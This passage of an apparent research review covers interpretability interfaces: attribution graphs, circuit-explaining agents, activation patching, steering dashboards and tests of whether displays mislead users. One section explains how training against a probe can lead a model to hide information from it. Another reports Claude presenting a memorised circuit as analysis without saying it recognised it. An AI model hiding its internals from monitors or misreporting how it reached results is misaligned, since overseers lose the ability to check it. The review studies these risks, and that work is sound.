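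Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones into "supernodes". When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered here, so the researchers grouped the three features together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

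The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in that model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the diagram predicts. Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so results before that layer can match the diagram automatically. The researchers also usually picked the layer range with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

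### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how this model completes "calc: 36+59=". Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems, so they could plot each feature's activity on a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular pattern of dots can mean it responds to particular last digits.

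The graph showed several parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for that combination, which promoted sums ending in 5. In another, features for the approximate size of the two numbers led to a sum of roughly 92. Together, these two paths favoured 95.

Suppressing the feature for the final 6 left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. That would make sense if it had added 9 to itself and kept the final 8. If so, suppressing the final 9 should give an answer ending in 2, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The separation into paths therefore has good support, but this explanation of the wrong answers does not.

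The researchers also mislabelled features when they relied on ordinary text examples. They took one feature for a detector of sums ending in 5, but the grid showed that it responded specifically to a 6 plus a 9. For most subjects, nobody can draw up a grid of every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues expect mislabelling to be much worse for features such as those for refusal, which have many gradations.

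### What the graphs leave out, and the work of reading them

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose their published examples from these successes.

Ameisen and colleagues measure part of the gap with two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and other identifiable nodes rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the input tokens. In a representative case, a cross-layer transcoder with ten million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Pruning the graph also lowers completeness. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default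 setting.

These averages hide cases where the graph leaves out the most important step. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph showed that the answer came from features on the tokens after "(B)", but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step took place in the attention layers. In another example, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder is likely to do worst on unusual prompts like this one, which auditors have good reason to examine.

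Graphs also omit inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer about someone it wrongly treats as familiar, this is partly because those features did not activate. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional "Michael Batkin", but making such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

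The influences shown in a graph are a reasonable guide to nearby effects. The influence shown between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off (1 would be a perfect match). Predictions became much worse many layers away from the change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that using these methods and finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

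Reading a graph is slow even with a good interface. One interface lets a researcher click on a node to see its strongest connections and example texts, pin the important nodes and group them. Its developers found the raw graphs "not particularly useful" without it, and count it among their most important contributions. They report that a trained user can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, plus time for validation. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At that rate, an auditor with a thousand long conversations could read the graphs for only a tiny sample.

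### Open tools

For the first two months, outsiders could explore Anthropic's published graphs but had no official software for making their own. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) then announced a free library and a graph display on Neuronpedia, a website for examining the features of open models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes a graph for a model that already has transcoders and opens it in a browser, where the user can label and group its nodes. The user can also test an explanation by setting features to chosen values.

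Training the transcoder beforehand takes most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip. For the nine-billion-parameter version, with five million features, they estimate 3,844 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers an open library for this training, but most users will presumably choose a model that already has a trained transcoder.

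Researchers have also extended the graphs beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that process images and text, although human experts still work out the final circuit (the part of the network responsible for a behaviour). *DifFRACT* (2026) traces image generators. Each graph for the generator FLUX.1[dev] took an average of 46 minutes to produce. The graphs' attributions had a median rank correlation of 0.64 with the effects of switching off their sources in the original model.

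### Automatic grouping

Several recent methods are designed to remove the manual step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) runs additional prompts related to the original one, records how the features respond, and uses fixed rules to assign each feature one of four roles. Features with the same role and name form a group.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what they do in the computation. For each neuron, the program calculates how much every input token contributed to it and how much it contributed to each likely output. It scores both kinds of similarity between two neurons and combines the scores as

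similarity = 2 × input × output ÷ (input + output)

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, where a simple average would give 0.5. This helps separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions. A language model then describes each group. On questions like the Dallas one, its descriptions were about as useful as human descriptions for predicting the groups' inputs (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and more useful for predicting their effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). However, another language model made the predictions, so the usual caveat about automatic scores applies.

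A much simpler method is to give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to sort the features into groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this with GPT-5 mini for about five cents per heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a graph of around 585 features. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. For groups of roughly the same size, a language model picked out a member of the group from ten feature descriptions 81% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. This test favours the automatic method, which used such descriptions to form its groups. When the task was to recognise texts that activate a group, both sets of groups scored 82%.

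On 100 questions that required an intermediate state or country, the method found a group for that step in 97. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it, so the groups did affect the output. Finding the groups would not have been enough to show this, because GPT-5 mini was also given each question and could have inferred from it that a group for Texas should exist. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position.

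The low cost also makes it possible to search many graphs for something unexpected. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten for review, and found two interesting. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers before any mention of water. The model under study continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Nobody knows how many interesting graphs the language model discarded, and an auditor would need that number before relying on such a search.

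### AI agents as circuit explainers

An AI agent can go beyond sorting descriptions and run its own experiments. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small networks built to carry out known programs, such as computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Because they knew each network's program, they could mark explanations right or wrong. The agent receives the relevant components, observes their activations, proposes a role for each, and writes and runs code to test the proposal. If the test refutes it, the agent tries again.

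They ran the agent with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role out of five categories | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the component's description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

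The first row is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category and always choosing that category would score 44%. The descriptions are closer to what a user would read, and on those even the best models averaged only slightly better than "partially correct". The circuits were also small, averaging about two components, and the agent did not have to find them. On a more realistic circuit, which adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components.

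The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code crashed or they left questions unresolved. Newer models may well write better code, but their tests might still not distinguish between two explanations.

Tests on famous circuits can make agents look better than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that Claude had memorised a published circuit, including the exact location and function of each attention head, but did not mention recognising it during the analysis. For another circuit, Claude guessed a similar high-level algorithm without running any experiments. Khan and colleagues excluded the memorised circuit from their benchmark for this reason. An interface that presents an agent's explanation should therefore link each claim to the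 experiment that supports it, and mark any claim for which the agent ran no experiment or its code failed.

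## Letting users change the model's internals

A display can show that information is present in a model's activations, but the model's output may not depend on it. In PatchLens's grid, for example, a word can rank high at layer 10 and have no effect because later layers overwrite it. To find out whether the model uses what it represents, someone has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. The philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' workshop could only look at activations, and they noticed this limitation. One called it "only a partial view", and several described the kind of experiment they would have liked to run.

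### Moving a state from one sentence to another

That experiment is activation patching, which takes two prompts and three runs of the model. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris". The target prompt has "Colosseum" in place of "Eiffel Tower", and the model completes it with "Rome". In the third run, the program processes the target prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer l and one position i:

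hᵢˡ (target) ← hᵢˡ (source)

If the answer shifts to "Paris", the inserted activation carried enough information to change it. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information was probably somewhere else. The two prompts should differ as little as possible, because the inserted activation carries over every difference between them.

In PatchLens, the user makes the replacement by dragging a cell. In one example, the layer 20 cell at "Tower" lists "France" first and "Paris" third. When the user drops it on the last piece of "Colosseum", a third grid opens with the changed cells marked in colour. This grid ends in "Paris", which shows that the words the user read in the cell matter to the answer.

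The result of a single patch applies only to one layer, one position and one pair of prompts. The same information may exist elsewhere, so researchers usually repeat the patch across many layers, positions and prompts before drawing a general conclusion. Lincroft and colleagues left out patching at several locations to keep the idea simple. They also point out that a researcher can use a patch with no effect to decide where to look next, but a beginner can't distinguish it from a badly written prompt or a broken tool.

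### What 61 beginners did with PatchLens

Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens against Transformer Explainer, which lets people edit the input text and some settings of GPT-2 but not its activations. They recruited 61 people online with no formal background in AI and assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. After using their tool, each person answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

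The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 answers in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the comparison is inconclusive, though a sizeable advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 answers or more. One question relied on the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer's material used, and excluding that question reduces the gap to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group also started with more interest in learning about AI, and nobody took the test beforehand.

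The groups differed much more in what they tried. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. Part of the reason must be the design of the tools, since PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. PatchLens users also borrowed heavily from the tutorial. One tutorial prompt refers to a favourite colour mentioned earlier and leaves the model to name it, to show that the model has no access to earlier conversations. One participant ran the same test with a favourite kind of pet. A tutorial's examples may therefore strongly influence what people go on to investigate.

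PatchLens users reported slightly lower mental demand than the other group, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8. The other three ratings of the experience showed no clear difference. More PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface (35%, against 10% in the other group), but fewer mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge (10% against 45%). One person spent a long time on the dragging and said, "I don't think I got it to work".

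PatchLens users may have overestimated what they had learned. They rated their understanding at 3.45 out of 5 and answered 57% of the questions correctly, while the other group rated theirs at 3.30 and answered 67% correctly. The difference in ratings could easily be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that the questions covered only what both tools could teach, so the study doesn't show whether people drew the right conclusions from a patch.

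### Correcting an answer without finding the fault

A smaller study came closer to testing this. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool called SemanticLens and asked them to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The tool lists sparse autoencoder features by their attribution to the answer, and gives the user a control m for each one:

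a′ = a(1 + m)

Here a is the feature's activation. Setting m to −1 switches the feature off, and setting m to 1 doubles its activation. In one task, words written across an image made CLIP misclassify it. In the other, CLIP labeled a person with a lower-status job when a woman replaced a man in the picture.

Participants first worked from the attributions alone and then received the controls. All eight then began testing their hypotheses by intervening, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on whether the explanation sounded plausible. Because the controls always came second, growing familiarity with the task may account for some of this change.

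Seven of the eight participants identified the problem with written words, and all eight identified the gender bias. But all eight corrected both errors, including some who had not identified the fault or the feature responsible. A user can apparently switch off high-ranking features until the right answer appears, which is little evidence that the model will get the next image right. Participants worried that a correction might not generalise, and that changing one feature might affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. An interface for auditors should therefore rerun each correction on other cases, including ones the model already gets right.

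### TalkTuner

TalkTuner gives the same combination of display and control to people who just want advice from a chatbot. It shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change each one. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model, and describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024).

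Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with these attributes. They found no suitable real ones, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. They then trained a linear probe for each category, such as "older adult":

p = σ(θᵀh)

Here h is the activation at one layer, θ is the direction that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. To obtain h, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the conversation and took the activation at the sentence's last token. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time.

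Such accuracy doesn't show that the estimate affects the chatbot's answers, so Chen and colleagues also added a multiple of each direction to the activations in layers 20 to 29. For each attribute, they asked the chatbot 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then gave GPT-4 two answers to each question, produced under opposite settings, and asked it to match each answer to its setting. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 80–93% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

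A second set of probes did better, at 93–100%. Chen and colleagues trained these on the last token of the user's own message, without the added sentence. They were slightly worse at reading the attributes (91–96%), so the best direction for detecting an attribute was not the best one for changing it. TalkTuner uses the first set for its display and the second for its controls. Users see a single bar for each estimate, with nothing to suggest that reading it and changing it involve different directions.

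The dashboard sits to the left of the chat. Every attribute starts as "unknown", and the dashboard shows the most likely category with a percentage as the conversation goes on. Users can click an arrow to pin a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. This can change the content of the answer as well as its tone. The chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

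### What TalkTuner's users found

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard, and one with the dashboard and its controls. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Chen and colleagues did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check the dashboard's estimate of it.

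These percentages combine two kinds of error, because the chatbot may represent the user incorrectly or the probe may misread that representation. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard classified him as female. The dashboard had his gender wrong, but it apparently showed the chatbot's representation of him correctly, which is what it needs to do to explain the chatbot's advice. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases.

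Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set the socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Three noticed that answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male. But not everyone wanted the chatbot to ignore such attributes. The man who got the dresses would have welcomed stereotypical advice for men.

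These findings are leads for further testing more than measurements of bias. A chatbot's answers can vary from one run to the next, so a single rewritten answer is weak evidence. A pin also pushes the activations by a fixed amount, which may be more than any real conversation would. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the four attributes are independent in the model. If they overlap, lowering a user's status might also lower the model's estimate of their education.

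Participants liked the dashboard, on average rating their wish to see the chatbot's estimates at 6.11 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven had privacy concerns. But 16 of the 19 were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology, so the ratings may not apply to the general public.

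### Successors that only show or only steer

Several later projects develop one half of TalkTuner. Arora and colleagues work on reading the model's internals, and have started to trace its inferences about the user to individual neurons. In one of their prompts, the user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves, which requires the model to assign the user a gender. They describe the prompts as fairly contrived and leave more study of these circuits to future work.

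Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, let people who are writing instructions for a custom chatbot see its predicted traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. Users can edit the instructions and watch the predictions change, but they can't alter the activations directly. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits compared with the internal scores. The display increased their trust in the chatbot without changing how they revised their instructions, which is worrying if the scores are wrong.

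In the same team's follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), the display updates after every message. One participant described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, although its internal empathy score had been negative throughout the conversation. The team counts this as the participant's error. They had found that the scores closely matched the level of empathy that various instructions asked for, but this is a correlation. Steering the empathy direction in that conversation and comparing the replies would have been a better test of whether the score or the participant was right.

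In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and give users a control without showing them the model's state. In one version, a slider from −100 to 100 moves restaurant or gift suggestions from budget to luxury. In a second, users set the steering strength by choosing between pairs of answers before the conversation, and in a third, the system infers it from their replies. Steering too strongly damages the text, so Bo and colleagues measured the range of strengths that works for the model and scaled the slider to match.

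Fourteen people tried all three versions and an ordinary chatbot. The suggestions matched people's stated preferences better with the slider (a correlation of 0.46) than with prompting alone (0.11). The second version had the highest correlation, 0.59, but steering probably wasn't the reason. The steering strength it chose was almost unrelated to what the chatbot suggested (0.04), partly because users typed requests that overrode a bad setting. Ratings of satisfaction and perceived control didn't differ significantly between the ordinary chatbot and any of the steered ones. Some participants wanted to edit what the third version had learned about them.

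### Clarity, a model built for steering

Clarity, a chatbot from the company Guide Labs, lets users see the concepts behind an answer and change them. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced it in June as an invitation-only research preview. One panel lists the concepts behind each chunk of the answer and the most similar passages in the training data. A steering button lets users search for a concept and amplify or suppress it. In the company's example, a user asks about African fauna, amplifies "Marine Sea Life" and gets an answer about fish, which a second panel shows beside the original.

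Clarity runs on a version of Steerling-8B, a model that Guide Labs trained to pass its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, argues that this makes control more reliable than adding directions to an ordinary model after training, because the score of each output token is a linear function of the concept activations. In a test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, a language model rated how well the text expressed the concept. Steering raised this rating from 0.015 to 0.783, but the rating for text quality fell 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371.

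Nguyen presents this as a good trade, but the test doesn't include an ordinary model steered in the usual way, so it can't show that the special design works better. The design may also make the model less capable. In Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, above LLaMA2 7B at 48.2 but below LLaDA 8B at 61.8. Both of those models used about twice as much computation in training, so it is hard to say how much the concept layer reduces performance. Guide Labs demonstrates Clarity but provides no user study.

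Plant and Guo also suppress a concept to make a description of a computer scientist gender-neutral, and say this gives more confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. That conclusion goes too far, because a chatbot that uses neutral wording in one answer could still make biased decisions about applicants.

### The side effects of a slider

A slider labelled "concise" suggests that it changes one thing. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how far this is true for 67 behaviours in three open models. They steered with the usual formula:

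h′ = h + α n̄ v

Here v is a unit vector for the behaviour, α is the strength the user sets, and n̄ adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer. They generated answers at five strengths for every behaviour they could steer reliably (47 to 52 of the 67, depending on the model). Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20–0.25 points across the slider's full range, but random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variance.

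Two traits can also have opposite side effects on each other when steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This undermines the common safety check of measuring the angle between two directions, on the assumption that nearly perpendicular ones won't affect each other. The angle is the same whichever direction is steered, so it cannot predict opposite effects. How close a direction was to the one for refusing requests also failed to predict how much steering along it would affect refusals.

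Ong and colleagues' alternative estimates how steering will affect later layers, using only runs without steering. For the large side effects it flagged, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68–78% of the time. An interface could show these predictions next to the slider, as long as it makes clear that roughly a quarter of them will be wrong.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reviews research finding that steering can also make a model less capable, and that its effects vary between prompts, concepts and models. The paper also compares each steering direction with others of the same length, including some made from shuffled labels. Users would benefit from the same comparison, because if steering in a random direction by the same amount changes the answer just as much, the original change is poor evidence that the model uses the labelled concept. An interface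 could also cap an activation instead of adding to it, as Huang and colleagues suggest for Latent Mirror, their proposed tool for correcting a chatbot's assumptions about its user. A cap would not change activations already below the limit, which might reduce side effects, but nobody has tested this in Latent Mirror.

### Training a model on feedback about its internals

Steering stops when the user turns it off, but training a model on people's feedback about how it reaches its decisions would make a lasting change. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed this in 2018 to address discrimination that is hard to spot, as well as bad ways of deciding that cause no visible harm in the situations that occur in training. Such feedback might teach a model to make the right decisions "for the right reasons".

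This is technically feasible because most interpretability methods are differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how each weight affects what the interface shows. Suppose developers don't want a chatbot to use its estimate of the user's age, and a probe reads that estimate as vᵀh. They could add a penalty to the normal training objective:

L = L_task + λ(vᵀh)²

Training now lowers the penalty along with the errors on the task. The model could lower the penalty by no longer estimating age, which is what the developers want. But it could also store the same estimate along another direction u, at right angles to v. The probe would then read zero while later layers continued to use the age. If knowing the age helps with the task, training may favour moving the estimate over removing it, because the model can then still use the age.

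This is why Olah and colleagues warn that such training "may lead to the model fooling us". This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because the objective rewards anything that improves the reading.

Researchers still disagree about whether to train models on signals from their internals. Opponents argue that a view of the internals is most valuable as an independent check, and that training against it could leave the model faulty while hiding the fault from developers. Supporters reply that ordinary training has a similar weakness, because a model that learns from ratings of its answers can learn to please the raters. They argue that leaving information about the internals out of training means accepting faults that developers could never find from outputs alone.

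The risk depends largely on how directly readings of a model's internals affect its training. Researchers used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to find faulty training examples behind its Russian replies. They could correct those examples without rewarding the model for better descriptions, which seems fairly safe. Choosing between finished models by their internal readings creates some pressure towards models that merely look good. Including the readings in the training objective applies that pressure at every step.

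Developers who take that last route could use a second method only for testing. After training the model, they could train a new probe to look for the age estimate in other directions, or compare the model's answers to users who differ only in age. If the new probe finds the estimate and the developers penalise that too, the probe is no longer an independent test. The second method may also miss the same things as the first.

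The participants who corrected CLIP's answers without identifying the fault would presumably have approved of the corrected displays, so a model trained on such human feedback could learn the same superficial fix.

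## Testing whether an interface informs or misleads people

People can get the answer they want from an interface without understanding the model, as some did when debugging CLIP, so a satisfied user is weak evidence that the interface works. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed a stricter criterion, "interfaces that do not mislead". An interface fails this criterion if using it leads people to false conclusions about the model, even if everything on the screen is accurate.

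*Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (Mackinlay, 1986) similarly requires a chart to encode all the facts in a given set and only those facts. Mackinlay used this rule to reject bad charts in a program that designs them automatically. A chart breaks the rule if it gives each car a bar whose length indicates the car's country of origin. The countries have no order, but longer bars for the American cars make them look longer or better than the others.

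Both halves of the rule apply to displays of a network. Mackinlay proves that position on an axis cannot show a one-to-many relation if each item has a single mark, because a mark can't be in two places. A map that gives each neuron one position therefore can't show that a neuron responds to both cats and cars. With a list of features sorted by activation, readers may instead infer something the list doesn't show, that the top feature contributed most to the answer.

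Mackinlay could find such faults by reasoning about the conventions of charts, because the data were given. But the facts about a network are estimates, and nobody can predict everything that people will conclude from them. Even for charts, Mackinlay said that no tested theory of perception could prove which design people would read more accurately. It therefore makes sense to test an interface in stages, checking first whether the display matches the model, then whether people read it correctly, and finally whether they predict or decide better with it than without it.

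### Comparing the display with the model

Researchers can do the first check without any users. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a component on one input as

effect = M(original run) − M(run with the component's activations replaced)

where M is a score for the behaviour in question, such as the probability of the correct answer. If a display ranks components by importance, its ranking should agree with the ranking by effect. Suppose a display gives three features importances of 5, 3 and 1, but replacing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.02 and 0.10 (the numbers are invented). The display has the top feature right and the other two in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5.

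A display can also identify something important and still leave out much of the explanation. Barez and colleagues measure this with two ratios:

necessity = 1 − (average score with the group replaced) ÷ (average score of the original model)

sufficiency = (average score with everything else replaced) ÷ (average score of the original model)

If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.8, and replacing the displayed group lowers this to 0.2, the group's necessity is 0.75. If the probability is 0.4 when only that group works normally, its sufficiency is 0.5, so other parts of the model must also matter. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with different random seeds and reworded inputs. A finding that disappears when the question is reworded probably isn't worth displaying.

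An evaluation can easily check a display against the wrong thing. ELIA, a web tool by Eidt and Feldhus, runs three kinds of analysis on the language model OLMo-2 and has a second model explain the resulting charts in plain language. The second model then splits its explanations into separate claims. A program checks these claims against the data behind the charts and uses the second model again to judge those it can't check numerically. Of 667 claims, 628 passed.

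One claim that passed was that the token "of" had helped to connect "capital" with "France" and ensured that the model answered "Paris". The only evidence was that the token's average attribution exceeded a threshold. This shows that the text agrees with the heatmap, but not that "of" had this effect in the model. Eidt and Feldhus tested the circuits behind some of the charts, and found that switching off the features they had identified changed the output much more than switching off random ones. The written explanations need the same kind of test.

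### What people take from the display

Even professionals can misread an accurate display. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two popular tools that show how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. They planted common faults in a dataset, observed 11 data scientists working with the tools, and then surveyed 197. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and the researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. The tools explained models simpler than neural networks, whose internals are presumably harder to read.

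The results for ELIA look much better, but they can't show that the tool's explanations helped, because the study reports no condition without them. Eidt and Feldhus asked 18 computer science students three multiple-choice questions about each of the tool's three pages. Novices averaged 0.95, students with intermediate experience 0.98 and experts 1.00. The students might have answered just as well from the charts alone, and they often relied on the study's facilitator for context.

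Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that ELIA reduced the barriers for beginners. The gap between novices and experts was less than half a question out of nine, but the questions may have been too easy. The sample was also small. With 18 people, the observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have mattered a great deal.

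A better test would include questions designed to reveal false conclusions. Researchers could show people a list of features sorted by activation and ask which one contributed most to the answer. The correct response is that the list doesn't show this. They could also show people a search that found nothing and ask what they can conclude from it. Barez and colleagues recommend saying, for example, that no deception circuit appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. The test could measure whether readers notice the difference.

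Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring how much people agree on what an explanation means. Low agreement would be a warning sign, but high agreement alone proves little, because people can all misread an explanation in the same way. For example, everyone who looks at Mackinlay's bar chart might agree that the American cars rank highest, even though the data don't rank the cars.

### Predicting the model with and without help

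A person who has learned something true about a model should be able to predict what it will do next. Barez and colleagues turn this into a measure called explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict 70% of a model's answers correctly with a display and 62% without it, the display's utility is 8 percentage points. The test cases must be new to the participants, who might otherwise just remember the model's answers. The same subtraction works for other measures, such as the share of errors that people fix.

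The second term is essential because people can often predict a good deal without help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured both terms for explanations that GPT-4 wrote of its own answers. These explanations aren't based on measurements of the model's internals, but the method would work equally well for a display of features.

Each of the 28 participants saw a yes/no question and the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4). They then predicted the robot's answer to a related question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation of its first answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, about 65% of the way to the maximum, but accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, about 5% of the way.

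Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's ability to anticipate the model, but this seems too generous. The test had 100 questions of each of seven kinds, so the gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. They acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect small effects. The rise in confidence is much larger, although some of it may come from seeing the same questions a second time. A group that went through both phases without explanations would have shown how much of the rise came from repetition.

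The results also depended on how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions. Seeing the explanation raised accuracy from 76% to 82% on questions that added relevant facts to the original, but lowered it from 56% to 54% on questions written by GPT-3.5. The hardest questions changed an assumption, for example by asking about a visit from a president of France instead of a king. Participants got 36% of these right without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. An average over all seven kinds of question hides these differences, and a developer could make an explanation look better by choosing favourable questions.

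Some explanations led participants to predict incorrectly. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a participant inferred that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how an explanation can be persuasive without containing what determines the model's next answer.

They also ran the test with language models in place of people, and got much larger gains. Averaged over the conditions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 0.31 and a stronger model's by about 0.15. The comparison with people is imperfect because these averages include explanations from two other models. On the questions that people answered, a language model agreed with the person's prediction only about 60% of the time. An interface may therefore do very little for real users even if it helps simulated ones.

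Better predictions don't guarantee better decisions either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Every version of the model made the same predictions, but some used two inputs and others eight, and participants could see the formula in only some versions.

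People who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow the model more closely. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload was the cause. This is worrying for oversight, because an auditor's job is mostly to notice such mistakes. It also shows why it isn't enough to test only whether people can predict a model's output.

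### Trust, and what a null result means

Neural Transparency, which displays a custom chatbot's predicted traits, is one of the few interfaces to internals that researchers have tested on ordinary users with a control group. Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that provides emotional support. Everyone first rated how strongly they expected the chatbot to show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Then 42 of them saw the display, and the other 38 continued without it.

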